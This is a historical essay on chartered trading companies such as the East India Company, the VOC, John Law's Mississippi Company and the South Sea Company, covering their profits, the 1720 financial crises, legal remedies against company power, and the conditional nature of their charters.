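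Some people bought stock to gain influence over appointments in India. Adam Smith wrote that a man of moderate fortune might want a vote at shareholders' meetings because it gave him a share "in the appointment of the plunderers of India". A well-paid post there for a son or nephew could be worth much more than the dividend.

Who paid for the dividends is less clear. Rickards calculated that the China trade made a profit of only £276,413 in 1820–21, too little to cover them, which would mean that much of the shareholders' income came from Indian taxpayers. By Melvill's accounts, the trade covered the dividends and the interest on the company's debt with £437,585 to spare, so the income would have come mainly from people in Britain who bought tea.

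Investors in the VOC did better, at least if they bought early. More than 1,100 people subscribed in Amsterdam in 1602, including some servants and craftsmen, although wealthy merchants put in most of the money. Over the company's lifetime, dividends averaged about 18 percent a year on the original investment, but once the share price had risen to four or five times its starting level, they paid a new buyer only about 4 percent.

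Sailors and soldiers took far greater risks for their wages. Nearly a million people left Europe on VOC ships over two centuries, and little more than a third of that number came back. Some of the rest settled in Asia, but a great many died. A large share of those who left were Germans and other foreigners, so Dutch families did not bear the whole loss.

### Bengal

In 1765 Robert Clive told the company's directors to expect a surplus of about £1.65 million a year from the taxes of Bengal, after the costs of government and the army. The company had previously sent silver to India to pay for the goods it exported. Now it could buy many of them with Bengal's taxes, so Bengalis were in effect paying for cloth and silk that the company sold in London. War and administration soon consumed much of the expected surplus. Even so, the £400,000 a year for the British Treasury equaled almost a quarter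 of what Clive had forecast.

The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. Smith thought that the drought alone would probably have caused only a severe shortage, and that company officials' restrictions on the rice trade had perhaps helped turn it into a famine. The company kept collecting taxes. Warren Hastings reported in 1772 that at least a third of Bengal's people had died, yet net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768. He explained that officials had "violently kept up" the revenue to its former level. One method was to charge the survivors in a village for the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled. The company raised its dividend to 12.5 percent in 1771.

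Hastings's estimate is the source of the often-repeated figure of 10 million deaths. He had no census, and he could blame the province's condition on others because he had just taken it over. Rajat Datta, a historian of the Bengal economy, has argued that the famine struck some districts much harder than others and killed far fewer people. William Dalrymple gives a figure of about 1.2 million in *The Anarchy* (2019). Even the lower number is about a seventh of Britain's population at the time.

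### How the gains compare

A labourer's family of five in England might have lived on £30 a year around 1800. If tea was worth 3 percent of that income to them, they gained about 18 shillings a year from having it. By Rickards's figures for the late 1820s, the monopoly cost five people about 5 shillings a year. Most tea drinkers were therefore better off than they would have been without tea, but worse off than if private merchants had supplied it. The payments from Bengal saved a family of that size about 5 shillings a year at most, for a few years around 1770. A shareholder with £1,000 of stock received £105 a year in the 1820s, more than the combined income of three such families.

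The dividends are the most certain of these gains, because the company recorded them. The value of tea depends on Hersh and Voth's assumptions, and the cost of the monopoly depends on what private merchants would have charged. The household gains are not comparable with the losses in Bengal under any reasonable assumptions.

Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback found a similar division within Britain from 1860 to 1912, after the East India Company had lost its power to govern. Their study of investment and public spending across the British Empire, *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), concluded that wealthy investors had profited from the empire, while middle-class taxpayers had borne much of the cost of defending it.

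## Companies that ran the home economy: France and Britain in 1720

The English and Dutch East India companies governed people thousands of miles from London and Amsterdam. By early 1720, a French company with a colony in Louisiana was also collecting taxes in France and issuing the country's money, so people in France could not count on distance to protect them from it. That same year, the South Sea Company took over most of Britain's national debt.

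### John Law's bank and company

When Louis XIV died in 1715, he left debts of about 2.8 billion livres, roughly what France produced in a year. (A livre was worth almost one-fifteenth of a pound sterling, according to the magazine Financial History.) The economic historian François Velde calculates in *Government Equity and Money* (2003) that the interest was nearly twice the money available to pay it.

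John Law was a Scottish gambler and writer on economics who had escaped a death sentence in London for killing a man in a duel. He proposed a state bank to the regent, the Duke of Orléans, who ruled for the five-year-old Louis XV. Velde recounts in *Law's System* that royal advisers thought a bank could never work under an absolute monarch, because the king would always be tempted to raid it. Law replied that an enlightened prince would see that the bank was worth more if he left it alone.

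The government turned down the state bank but let Law open a private one in May 1716. The bank promised to redeem its notes for a fixed number of silver coins, which protected holders when the king changed the coins' official value. Tax offices accepted the notes and paid out coin for them. People trusted them, and 39.5 million livres' worth were in circulation when the king bought out the bank's shareholders in December 1718. Law stayed in charge. From 1719 the bank promised only a sum in livres for new notes, and the government decided how much silver a livre contained.

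In 1717 Law had also founded the Company of the West, better known as the Mississippi Company, to develop Louisiana. It then took over one public function after another:

- **August 1718:** the tobacco monopoly
- **May 1719:** the French companies that traded with India and China
- **July 1719:** the royal mints, for nine years, at a price of 50 million livres
- **August 1719:** the General Farms, which collected most taxes on goods, for 52 million livres a year, and the collection of direct taxes
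- **February 1720:** the bank

The company now collected about 90 percent of French taxes and had begun to absorb the national debt. A family with 10,000 livres of government annuities at 4 percent, for example, had been receiving 400 livres a year. The company lent the king money at 3 percent to repay the family, which he could legally do without its consent. The family received a draft for 10,000 livres, enough to buy two new shares at 5,000 livres each. Law later promised a dividend of 200 livres a share, so two shares would match the family's old income if the company could pay the dividend. The king now paid only 300 livres a year on this debt, and the company had to cover the other 100 from its profits on taxes and trade.

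Many people wanted the shares because the price kept rising. A share cost about 250 livres in May 1718, 1,000 in July 1719, more than 5,000 that September and about 10,000 in January 1720. Law helped raise the price by lending money against shares and buying them back. Velde estimates that at their peak the shares cost two to five times what the company's likely earnings could justify.

### The finance minister's decrees

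On 5 January 1720 Law became finance minister while still running the company and the bank. According to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *The Rise and Fall of John Law*, big investors began selling their shares around this time and insisted on coin, which nearly emptied the bank. Law used his new office to make people rely on paper money. By the end of January creditors throughout France had to accept the bank's notes. On 27 February a decree made it illegal to own more than 500 livres in gold or silver coin or to pay more than 100 livres in anything but notes. On 1 April another decree cancelled every contract clause that required payment in gold or silver.

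On 5 March, the company offered to buy any of its shares for 9,000 livres. By late May it had spent another 1.2 billion livres on 27 percent of its own stock, paying in new notes. The value of notes outstanding rose from 769 million livres at the end of 1719 to 2.2 billion at the end of May, almost twice the value of all the coin in France.

On 21 May Law announced that the notes would lose half their face value by December and that the official share price would fall to 5,000 livres. Public anger forced the government to cancel the decree within a week. The regent dismissed Law and put him under house arrest, but took him back within days, probably because nobody else could save the system. In July the bank stopped paying coin for notes after crowds fought to reach its counters. From 1 November the notes were no longer legal tender, and Law left France in December.

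### What the French got back

In January 1721 the government ordered everyone who held notes, shares or other paper from the system to hand it in and explain how they had acquired it. This operation, called the Visa, lasted until September 1722. Officials left claims of 500 livres or less untouched and cut the rest by 39 percent on average, though someone who gave no explanation might keep only 5 percent. In exchange people received certificates for low-interest government bonds, which sold for about a quarter of their face value in 1722. Velde estimates that the average noteholder got back about 20 percent.

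The family with 10,000 livres of annuities would therefore have ended up with about 2,000 livres if it had taken notes and kept them. If it had taken two full shares instead, it would have ended up with about 0.6 of a share, worth some 600 livres, after the exchange of three old shares for every two new ones and the average cut in the Visa.

The damage reached people who had never bought a share. Anyone who had lent money had to accept repayment in notes at face value, which was a windfall for debtors. Prices in Paris rose by 25 percent in January 1720 alone. The treasury gained little, since its yearly interest bill fell only slightly between 1717 and 1724. Officials cancelled 190 million livres of debt through a special tax on about two hundred people who had made large profits. In 1722 the government publicly burned the Visa's records.

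### The South Sea conversion

The South Sea Company, founded in 1711, had a monopoly on British trade with Spanish America, but most of its income came from interest on the government debt it held. In January 1720 it offered to take over most of the debt the government owed directly to the public. To beat a rival bid from the Bank of England, the company raised its fixed payment to the government from £1.5 million to about £4.2 million and added a larger charge on the debt it converted. Velde (2025), in *Britain's Debt Restructuring, 1717–22*, shows that the company could afford these terms only if its stock traded at more than one and a half times its face value.

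For every £100 of debt it took over, the company could create stock with a face value of £100. If that stock traded at £300, a creditor owed £100 would receive a third of the new stock, and the company could sell the rest for about £200. The directors therefore wanted the highest possible price. The price rose from about £135 on 21 January to above £300 when the bill became law in April, and reached about £1,000 in the summer. Like Law, the directors lent people money against the company's own stock, some £11.3 million in all. Many of the government's creditors signed over their annuities before the company had told them how much stock they would get.

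Some members of Parliament had seen the danger. Paul's *Archibald Hutcheson's Reputation as an Economic Thinker* describes how Hutcheson, a member of the Commons, opposed the conversion and proposed to pay off the whole debt with higher taxes on land. Ministers had other reasons to support the company. The full title of Grub Street Project's *A supplement to the reports of the Committee of Secrecy* refers to £574,500 of "fictitious stock" that the directors gave out to help the bill through Parliament. Recipients did not have to pay for the stock and could collect the gain if its price rose.

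By November the stock had fallen to about £200. Those who lost money included Queen Anne's Bounty, a fund that redistributed income among the Anglican clergy.

### The inquiry and the settlement of 1721

The Commons chose a Committee of Secrecy by ballot to examine the company's books. Parliament also passed a bill that barred the directors from leaving the country and made them disclose their property. According to British History Online, the Lords rejected the directors' petition against the bill. The company's cashier, Robert Knight, had already escaped abroad. A popular history reproduced by Bibliomania reports that his absence kept the committee from finishing its work.

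It still found that at least three ministers had taken bribes and speculated, according to AIM25's archive catalogue entry *South Sea Company*. The Commons expelled John Aislabie, the chancellor of the exchequer, and sent him to the Tower of London. It acquitted the Earl of Sunderland, who had headed the Treasury.

An act of 1721 confiscated most of the directors' estates, raising around £2 million for the company's victims. That was about a fifth of what the government's former creditors had lost. By April 1723, holders of long annuities who had converted had 75 to 83 percent of what they would have had if they had refused, while holders of shorter annuities had 59 to 74 percent. Owners of debt that the government could repay at any time had about half. Velde's totals imply that converted debt worth £26.8 million before the bubble had become £16.5 million in stock and cash, or 61 percent,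 not counting dividends.

Parliament could provide more relief by waiving the roughly £7 million that the company owed the government for the right to carry out the conversion. In 1721 the Commons voted 166 to 155 to waive £5 million, and Parliament waived the remaining £2 million in 1723. Taxpayers therefore paid for much of the relief. Many members had reportedly voted against waiving the money to please their constituents before the next election.

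The annuitants thought the settlement was unfair. They had sued the company in the spring of 1721, but Parliament took the dispute away from the courts. In August they crowded the corridors around the Commons and tore a minister's coat. Justices of the peace ordered them to disperse, and one protester answered, "you pick our pockets and then send us to goal for complaining". The House voted 78 to 29 against considering their petition.

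They had a good case, because by Velde's calculation Parliament could have spread the losses evenly and limited everyone's to about 18 percent, even without recovering the loans. Instead it let borrowers clear their debts by giving up the stock they had pledged and paying 10 percent of the loan. Someone who had borrowed £100 against stock worth £45 in 1721 could come out £45 ahead. More than a hundred members of Parliament were among the borrowers, and the 10 percent rule passed in committee by three votes.

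### Why British creditors recovered more

A French government bond with a face value of 100 livres sold for about 50 in 1718. Someone who received 100 livres in notes for it and kept them had about 20 livres in early 1722, when a livre contained a fifth less silver. In silver, this was about a third of the bond's 1718 price. A holder whose claim the Visa had not cut recovered about 40 percent. The British figure of 61 percent is clearly better, but part of the difference did not come from redress. The South Sea Company still received interest from the government on about £38 million of debt after the crash, so its stock kept some value whatever Parliament did.

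The South Sea Company also had less power to do damage than Law's company. Its directors had to bribe ministers, whereas Law was the finance minister and could draft his own decrees. The South Sea Company could issue bonds but could not force shopkeepers to accept them as money. The Treasury kept collecting taxes while Parliament investigated, and Britain could punish the directors without losing the people who ran its public finances, whereas the regent could not do without Law even for a week. The French king was also the largest shareholder in Law's company until June 1720, so the government that should have restrained Law had profited from the rising share price.

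The Bank of England's influence was mixed. Its bid in 1720 got taxpayers better terms but made the South Sea Company more dependent on a high share price. That September the Bank agreed to support the company's bonds, then backed out. But in 1722 it paid £4.2 million in cash for part of the company's income from the government, which let the company pay its most urgent debts. *Securitization of Sovereign Debt* (Quinn 2008) finds that the Bank, the East India Company and the South Sea Company together held 80 percent of the national debt by 1720, and that Britain dismantled this arrangement afterwards.

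Parliament could force the company to open its books, take the directors' property and cancel what the company owed the state. Parliament was hardly independent of the company, since *Going Bust!*, from the University of Nottingham, counts 462 of about 550 members of the Commons who had bought shares. But some of them had lost money, and many wanted to be re-elected. Eighty towns sent petitions, most calling for justice.

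France had no elected body with these powers. The Parlement of Paris was a law court that registered royal decrees. It opposed Law, but Financial History points out that the financiers whose business he threatened had strong influence in it. The regent banished it to Pontoise in July 1720. The Visa treated the smallest claimants better than Parliament did, since it paid them in full, at least on paper, but they had to rely on the goodwill of the same government that had made them use the notes.

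### Financial manias or corporate rule?

Much of what happened in London in 1720 can reasonably be described as wild speculation that had little to do with companies governing. That description fits France less well. The two companies look very different when compared by the functions that make up sovereign-scale power.

| Function | Mississippi Company in France | South Sea Company in Britain |
|---|---|---|
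| Revenue | Collected about 90 percent of taxes | Collected no taxes; received interest from the government |
| Money | Ran the mints and issued the legal currency | None |
| Force | Mostly relied on royal officers | None at home |
| Law | Its head made decrees as finance minister | Bribed ministers to get an act passed |
| Essential supply | Ran the salt monopoly | None |

Private contractors had collected French taxes and sold the king's salt long before Law, and the king still set the rates. The company's control of money was new. A baker in Paris who had never heard of Louisiana had to accept its notes and could sue only for their face value. In the spring of 1720, the company also used some force at home, paying armed men to seize vagrants in Paris for transport to Louisiana, until riots ended the practice. Law also fixed the share price and printed money to maintain it, so even the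 price was partly an act of government.

The South Sea Company had great influence over public finance, but it did not govern, and it had no comparable hold over people who owned neither its stock nor government debt. Most annuitants could have refused its offer, and those who did kept their annuities.

The French experience is strong evidence that distance had protected the countrymen of other companies. Once a company held these powers at home, being French did not protect people from it and gave them only a poor remedy. British creditors also suffered at home, and the redress they received in 1721 must have come from their own institutions. But they had property and could sue, petition and crowd the corridors of Parliament, and the company they faced had never controlled the currency or the taxes. Their partial success therefore does not show that Parliament could have restrained a company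 with Law's powers.

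## Rights of home nationals, colonists and conquered subjects

The annuitants who lost money in 1720 lived close enough to Parliament to crowd its corridors, but most people injured by chartered companies lived thousands of miles from an English judge, and many were not English.

### The award that Parliament erased

Thomas Skinner, a London merchant, complained that the East India Company's agents in Sumatra had assaulted him and taken his ship, his cargo, his house and an island he had bought from the king of Jambi. Charles II sent the complaint to the House of Lords. According to British History Online's *Debates in 1668*, the judges advised the Lords that the ordinary courts could compensate Skinner for the ship and goods, but not for the house and island. The Lords ruled on the whole complaint and awarded him £5,000 in 1668.

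The company petitioned the Commons. Its petition, printed in *Proceedings in Parliament (1668-81)*, objected that the Lords had refused it time to send to Asia for witnesses, and that some members of the Commons belonged to the company and would lose money. The first objection was fair, especially as the Lords had set the damages without a jury and nobody could appeal their decision. The second implied that a company should be harder to sue if members of Parliament owned part of it. The Commons nevertheless found that Skinner had breached its privileges and ordered his arrest. The Lords arrested and fined Sir Samuel Barnardiston, who had presented the company's petition.

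The quarrel lasted until February 1670, when the king asked both houses to erase their records of it so "that no Memory may remain of this Dispute between you". The Commons did so the same day, according to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 9*, although the entries stayed legible. Skinner never received the £5,000.

Skinner may not have deserved it. Paley (2017), in *Peers, Politics and the Price of Pepper*, concludes that he was a fantasist and an opportunist. She also finds he was close to the household of the Duke of York, the king's brother, which may help explain why the Lords heard him at all.

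### Interlopers in the English courts

In the early 1680s the company had Thomas Sandys's ship stopped on the Thames before it could sail for Asia, and sued him for £1,000 in damages. Pettigrew and Van Cleve explain that it sought only damages so that the court would not examine its power to confiscate interlopers' ships and goods.

The company relied on religion as well as the cost of its forts and diplomacy. Its lawyers argued that English subjects needed the king's permission to trade with non-Christians, who might tempt them away from their faith and were legally perpetual enemies. Henry Pollexfen, one of Sandys's lawyers, answered in a speech printed in 1696 as *The Argument of a Learned Counsel, upon an Action of the Case*. He said that if the king licensed such trade to protect his subjects' religion, he could hardly hand the task to a corporation, which had no soul and whose members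 changed whenever someone sold a share. He added that if non-Christians really were enemies, any Englishman could lawfully take their goods.

Pollexfen mainly argued that trade was free under the common law, Magna Carta and several medieval statutes. An act of 1624 had also abolished monopolies, with an exception for companies of merchants that kept order in a trade. He thought this exception covered the Levant Company, but not a company that did all the buying and selling itself. He added that the East India Company had not shown any loss, since it did not allege that Sandys had left too few goods in Asia to fill its ships or too few buyers in England.

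In 1685 the court of King's Bench ruled for the company. The court held that the king controlled foreign trade as he controlled war and peace, so he could grant it to whomever he chose. But Chief Justice Jeffreys warned that it would be hard to defend all of the company's powers to confiscate and imprison. The company then sued many other traders, and forty-five people asked the king to pardon them for breaking its monopoly.

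One of them was Jeffrey Nightingale, who also traded in Africa. After the revolution of 1688 he sued over a ship that the Royal African Company had seized and condemned in its own court. John Holt, who had defended the East India Company's charter a few years earlier, was by then chief justice. He had just decided in another 1689 case, *Beake v. Terrell*, that English judges could review a seizure in the East Indies even after a company court had approved it. The African company's lawyers first asked for a ruling on its charter, then declined to argue the point, and Nightingale won damages.

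In *Nightingale v. Bridges*, the court protected English traders' property from seizure through company courts abroad. Pettigrew and Van Cleve show that the case did not end the African monopoly, although some historians have treated it that way, since Nightingale's own lawyer said he was not challenging the charter as a whole. The company could still sell licences and ask customs officers to seize interlopers' cargoes, and it did both. Later in the 1690s, Holt held that even an order from the king did not excuse an unlawful seizure, and Sandys himself sued successfully over the stopping of his ship.

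English merchants had therefore gained a real remedy against companies from their own country. For many who traded in Africa, the property it protected included enslaved people. In 1689, Holt and the other senior judges had endorsed the view that enslaved Africans counted as merchandise in international trade.

### Deportation from India

Holt's decisions helped merchants whose ships and goods a company had taken, but did much less for people who lived under company rule. English courts held in 1693 and 1694 that English law did not apply in various colonies, and a company could end a resident's complaint by sending him home. In 1694 Elihu Yale, a former governor of Madras, appealed to the Privy Council in London because his successors had imprisoned him in Madras. *The First Fifty Appeals* records that the case lapsed three weeks after its first hearing because the company had ordered his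 return to England with all his goods.

William Bolts, who was born in Holland, joined the East India Company's service in Bengal in 1760 and made £90,000 in six years of private trade. Hallward's *William Bolts* (1920) describes how he and his partners evaded duties and forced Indian merchants to buy their goods at 30 to 50 percent above the market price. He resigned in 1766 but stayed in Calcutta to collect his debts. The governor, Harry Verelst, and his council accused him of intriguing with an Indian ruler and repeatedly ordered him to go home, which he did not want to do.

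In May 1768 Bolts took his complaints to a grand jury in Calcutta. The governor and council, sitting as judges, refused to swear in the witnesses the jury wanted to hear. The jurors protested in writing, and the court broke up. On 23 September soldiers surrounded Bolts's house. By his account they gave him two hours to pack, kept him under guard on a schooner for six days, and then put him on a ship to England.

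No court had ordered Bolts's deportation, and the directors' lawyers doubted that it was lawful. In their opinion, his office as an alderman of Calcutta gave him the right to live there, and the council had probably not removed him from it properly. But a lawyer had told the directors in 1767 that a former employee who sued over his deportation would "recover damages too trivial for the Company to regard". In 1770 the directors asked Parliament for a clear power to deport former employees. The bill failed, and the following year they sent the council a document under the company's seal authorising deportations anyway.

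Bolts responded with a book, *Considerations on India Affairs* (1772), in which he called it ridiculous to give traders unlimited sovereign power. Srivastava quotes the passage but wrongly describes Bolts as a member of Parliament. The company sued him in 1771, and SNAC's *Bolts, William, 1739-1808, merchant and speculator* dates his bankruptcy to 1773.

### The Supreme Court at Calcutta

The Regulating Act of 1773 led to a new Supreme Court, which opened at Calcutta in 1774. The Crown appointed its judges, so the governor and council no longer judged complaints against themselves there. The court could hear cases against British subjects and company employees throughout Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, and against anyone who lived in Calcutta. Indians could also sue in the court.

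Some Indian plaintiffs won large sums. In the Patna case of the late 1770s, a widow named Naderah Begum sued her late husband's nephew and the company's Indian law officers for seizing her husband's estate, and the court awarded her 300,000 rupees. One of the judges, John Hyde, kept notebooks that Hydebooks has transcribed. In November 1778 the judges found for a man whose imprisonment the defendant had prolonged, because the office involved had not been lawful, but they agreed that he should get very little if his treatment had been "substantially just". Two months later the court awarded an Indian plaintiff 1,000 rupees for nine days of false imprisonment by an Indian merchant, and Hyde noted that both men were rich.

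The company's government soon decided that the court was interfering with tax collection. In the winter of 1779–80 it sent troops to stop the court's officers from seizing the property of a landholder at Kasijora. Parliament largely took the government's side in an act of 1781, which barred the court from hearing revenue disputes and from judging the official acts of the governor-general and council.

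British residents kept an important advantage over their Indian neighbours. For serious crimes, a British subject anywhere in Bengal could be tried only in the Supreme Court, before a jury of his countrymen, while an Indian outside Calcutta came before the company's courts and had no jury. If a British planter beat a farmer two hundred miles from Calcutta, the farmer had to bring his witnesses to the city and might lose weeks of work. British nationality therefore protected people inside company territory, though often against complaints by Indians.

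The East India Company's government could deport British subjects from India. In February 1823 the acting governor-general, John Adam, cancelled James Silk Buckingham's licence to live there. Buckingham edited the *Calcutta Journal*, which had mocked the appointment of a clergyman to manage the government's stationery. He had to leave without a trial, which an act of Parliament clearly allowed by then.

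Adam could not deport an editor born in India, so he also required newspapers to hold a licence that the government could withdraw. The reformer Rammohun Roy and five other Indians asked the Supreme Court to reject the rule. The court registered it, and their appeal to the king failed. Buckingham fared better in London, where he founded a magazine and won a seat in the Commons in 1832. Two years later a select committee supported his claim for compensation, and the company eventually paid him a pension.

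### Colonists without seats in Parliament

Colonists in America and the West Indies were British subjects with their own assemblies and courts, which sometimes protected them from a company. In 1676, Jamaican courts ruled against the Royal African Company over its seizure of a ship, the *St George*. Pettigrew and Van Cleve think the decision was obviously flawed, but the Crown seems to have ignored the company's request to reverse it.

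The colonists had no such defence when Parliament acted for the company. The Tea Act of 1773 was meant to help the East India Company sell its surplus tea. It refunded the British duties on tea sent to America and let the company ship it there directly, through agents it chose. The tea would probably have cost Americans less than smuggled Dutch tea, even with the tax of threepence a pound they still had to pay. Many objected to the tax because Parliament had imposed it and they had no seats there. Merchants the company had not chosen as agents also stood to lose their trade. The Pennsylvania lawyer John Dickinson warned that the company had ruined Bengal and was now looking to America for plunder.

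In December 1773 a crowd in Boston threw 342 chests of the East India Company's tea into the harbour, and Parliament closed the port until the town compensated the company. The London weavers who rioted against calico had won their ban with the help of landowners who could vote. The Bostonians had friends in Parliament, but no member needed their votes. Being British therefore gave them little power to change the law, and they got rid of the tea tax by leaving the empire.

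### Settlers and Africans in Southern Rhodesia

White settlers under the British South Africa Company had more success, through political representation. From 1899 they elected four members of the council that made laws for Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. The British government had wanted more control over the company after company forces invaded the neighbouring Transvaal in the Jameson Raid. The company's nominees had a majority at first, but from 1908 the elected members outnumbered them.

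The settlers complained that the company put its shareholders first and treated unsold land as its own property. In 1918 the Privy Council decided that this land belonged to the Crown, which made governing the territory much less attractive to the company. The company wanted the territory to join South Africa, but in October 1922 settlers voted for self-government instead, by 8,774 votes to 5,989. Company rule ended the following year.

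About 34,000 white people and more than 800,000 Africans lived in the territory. The voting rules did not mention race, but their property, income and literacy requirements kept nearly all Africans from voting. The company had taken land and cattle from the Ndebele after conquering them in 1893. It taxed African households by the hut, and its officials forced men to work on mines and farms. The Ndebele and Shona rose against the company in 1896, but its forces and British troops defeated them.

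In the land case of 1918, a British humanitarian society paid for lawyers to argue that the territory belonged to its African inhabitants. The judges rejected both this claim and the company's. The end of company rule did not help Africans recover what they had lost. The British government kept a veto over laws that discriminated against them but hardly used it, and in 1930 the settlers' parliament reserved about half of the country's land for white people.

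### Claims that judges would not hear

The nawab of the Carnatic, in southern India, sued the East India Company in the Court of Chancery to make it account for revenues he had assigned to it by treaty. The court dismissed the case in 1793. According to the report of *Nabob of The Carnatic v East India Company*, the judges held that the nawab had dealt with the company "not as subjects, but as a neighbouring independent state". English courts had no jurisdiction over treaties between states.

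This reasoning let the company change its legal status to suit the case. It sued Sandys as a group of subjects whose rights came from the king, but it answered the nawab's suit as a foreign state, even though its directors worked near the court.

The decision helped establish the doctrine that courts do not judge acts of state, meaning acts of sovereign power in dealings with foreigners. Perreau-Saussine (2008), in *British Acts of State in English Courts*, distinguishes three justifications for the doctrine: that no law governs such acts, that international law governs them and so they fall outside the courts' authority, and that they are lawful in themselves.

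The act of state doctrine could leave people without a remedy even after they had become British subjects. In 1855 the last raja of Tanjore died without a son, and the East India Company took his private property along with his state. His widow won her case in the Crown's court at Madras, but the Privy Council reversed the decision in 1859 because the seizure was an act of state. In *Doss v. Secretary of State for India in Council* (1875), a judge held that creditors of the kingdom of Oudh could not have enforced a debt from 1794 against the king before the company annexed Oudh in 1856, or against the company afterwards.

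### The Armenians who sued Verelst

Bolts's trading agents in northern India were Armenian merchants. In 1768 Verelst had Indian rulers arrest several of them, who spent about five months in prison without learning why. The merchants were not British, and the arrests happened outside the company's territory. Three of them followed Bolts to London, probably at his expense, and asked the directors for compensation. The directors complained to the council in Bengal that the merchants' appearance "in this clamorous manner" might harm the company.

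One of the merchants, Johannes Padre Rafael, sued Verelst for false imprisonment. Verelst argued that the ruler of Oudh, an independent prince, had made the arrest. In *Rafael v. Verelst* (1775–76), the Court of Common Pleas found that the ruler had acted out of fear of the company, so Verelst was responsible. An English court could hear the case because the claim was for a personal injury and Verelst was now in England. The British Library catalogue of Verelst's papers shows that he had to pay damages and costs in the Armenians' suits and asked the company to reimburse him. Hallward blames the litigation for ruining him.

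The Armenians had no claim to the rights of Englishmen, yet they won damages over the same dispute that left Bolts bankrupt. Their nationality mattered less than their ability to reach London with enough money for a lawsuit. The nawab had plenty of money and access, but neither helped him. Rafael, one of the Armenians, sued one man for having him imprisoned, while the nawab's claim rested on a treaty, which allowed the company to present itself as a state.

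Nationality made the most difference when a company claimed to be using sovereign power. The company could not treat Nightingale as a foreign prince, and English judges were willing to examine what a company court had done to his ship. But he had to pay for the lawsuit, which most English sailors and soldiers in company service could not have afforded. The Bengali merchants whom Bolts had forced to buy his goods had even less chance of following him to London to sue.

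## Charters as conditional and expiring grants

A lawsuit could help only someone who had a claim and the money to pursue it. A charter gave the state a way to restrain a company on everyone's behalf, because the Crown or Parliament could take back what it had granted. The East India Company depended on its monopoly, so the state had leverage over it. But the state could use that leverage to raise money or help rival merchants as easily as to protect the public.

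### What the state could take back

In 1600, Elizabeth I granted the East India Company a charter for fifteen years. Her reasons included the honour of the nation and "the wealth of our people", according to the extract published as *Charter of the East India Company*. Accounts differ on when she could end the grant early. In his 2017 history, Bogart writes that she had to give two years' notice but hardly any justification. His 2015 working paper, *There can be no Partnership with the King*, ties the notice to a breach of the charter. *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements* describes a broader test of harm to the good of the state.

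In 1609 James I removed the expiry date from the East India Company's charter. The company could now keep its monopoly indefinitely, unless the king decided that it was not profitable to the Crown or the realm. By 1692 the monarch had to give three years' notice before ending it. Only the monarch could judge what was profitable, so people who thought they were paying too much for pepper could not invoke this condition.

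The Crown could also weaken the monopoly by licensing rivals. In 1617 James, as king of Scotland, chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the East India and Levant companies paid it to withdraw. A group that Charles I licensed in 1635 did more damage, because its ships seized several Indian vessels. Indian governments held the East India Company responsible, took its goods and imprisoned its agents. Some of the group's members later set up a fort near Madagascar and minted counterfeit coins there. These licences rewarded courtiers and their partners, but English buyers gained little because most of the voyages failed.

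### The accounts that Dutch investors wanted

The Dutch charter of 1602 ran for twenty-one years. It required the VOC's directors to present a general account in public after ten years, when investors could also withdraw their money. In 1609 Isaac le Maire, a large shareholder and former director, complained to the government about the company's management. In 1612 the States General excused the directors from presenting the account. Public accounts would have shown the company's enemies in the war with Spain how much money it had. Investors who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else.

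Angry pamphlets appeared when the Dutch East India Company's charter was due for renewal in 1622. One accused the directors of smearing the account books with bacon so that dogs would eat them. The States General renewed the charter for another twenty-one years, but let a committee of nine large shareholders inspect the accounts if they swore to keep them secret. The expiry date had given investors a chance to bargain for this concession, but small shareholders and Dutch people who owned no shares still could not see the accounts.

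### Paying repeatedly for one monopoly

Bogart sees Charles I's forced pepper loan of 1641 as the start of a pattern in which the English company lent money to each new government in return for a promise to respect its monopoly.

| Years | What the company paid or lent | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1649–50 | Offered a £6,000 loan, against £4,000 from rival traders | A merger with the rivals |
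| 1659 | £15,000 loan, after the government asked for £30,000 | Nothing lasting; the restored monarchy cancelled the debt |
| 1660–62 | Plate worth £3,000 for Charles II, £1,000 in cash for his brother and a £10,000 loan | A new charter |
| 1666–78 | £270,000 in loans | A charter confirming its privileges, and an end to lawsuits over captured ships |
| 1681–88 | A gift of about £10,000 to the king each New Year | Rejection of a rival company that had raised £1 million, and harsher penalties for interlopers |

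Most of this money went to the king or his wars. The rivals gained in 1650, when they joined the monopoly they had been attacking. None of the bargains required the company to lower its prices or let more people trade.

### The contest of the 1690s

After the revolution of 1688, the Commons tried to use the charter for broader purposes. *An Abstract of Proceed of the House of Commons*, an account that favours the company's opponents, describes how the House drew up new rules in 1691 and demanded security that the company's stock was worth £744,000 after debts. The company first agreed, then refused. In February 1692 the House asked William III to dissolve the company.

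William replied in November in a message recorded in the journal of the House of Commons. His judges had told him he must give three years' notice, and the Crown had promised not to let anyone else trade in the meantime. He feared the company would neglect a trade "whereof they would not long reap the Fruits", and that England might lose it altogether. His power to end the charter was a poor threat because using it could have hurt the country as well as the company.

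He had tried to bargain instead. His Privy Council had proposed thirty-two rules, including these:

- Nobody could own more than £10,000 of stock.
- The company had to sell its goods at public auction, in lots worth no more than £500.
- It had to export at least £100,000 of English goods a year.
- It had to supply the Crown with 500 tons of saltpetre a year, for gunpowder, at a fixed price.
- Its stock would last only twenty-one years, and the public could then subscribe to a new one.

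The auction rule would have helped small dealers, and the export rule would have helped English manufacturers. Saltpetre was the only product with a fixed price, and the Crown was the buyer.

In its answer, recorded in the House of Commons journal for 17 November 1692, the company rejected almost every important proposal, several of them as contrary to "natural right". It argued that a twenty-one-year limit was like making a man plant a great orchard and then taking his trees away. To oppose the fixed price, it told a story in which James I asked another trading company to bring home corn during a shortage. Its deputy promised corn but would not promise a price. The deputy, a keen hunter, said that if his dogs did not love the sport he might as well hunt with hogs. The king told him to do as well as he could, but to be sure to bring corn. A hostile pamphlet of 1693, *An Account of Some Transactions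 in the Honourable House of Commons*, reprinted the company's "Humble Answer" with a marginal note that "Insolent" would be more accurate.

In March 1693 the company missed the first quarterly payment, about £9,300, of a new tax on its stock. The penalty was the loss of its charter, so William could have ended the monopoly without notice. In October he gave the company a new charter instead, explaining that enforcing the penalty would disrupt its trade, especially in distant places. The Commons later investigated whether bribes had helped the company get it. In January 1694 the House declared that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless Parliament prohibited it.

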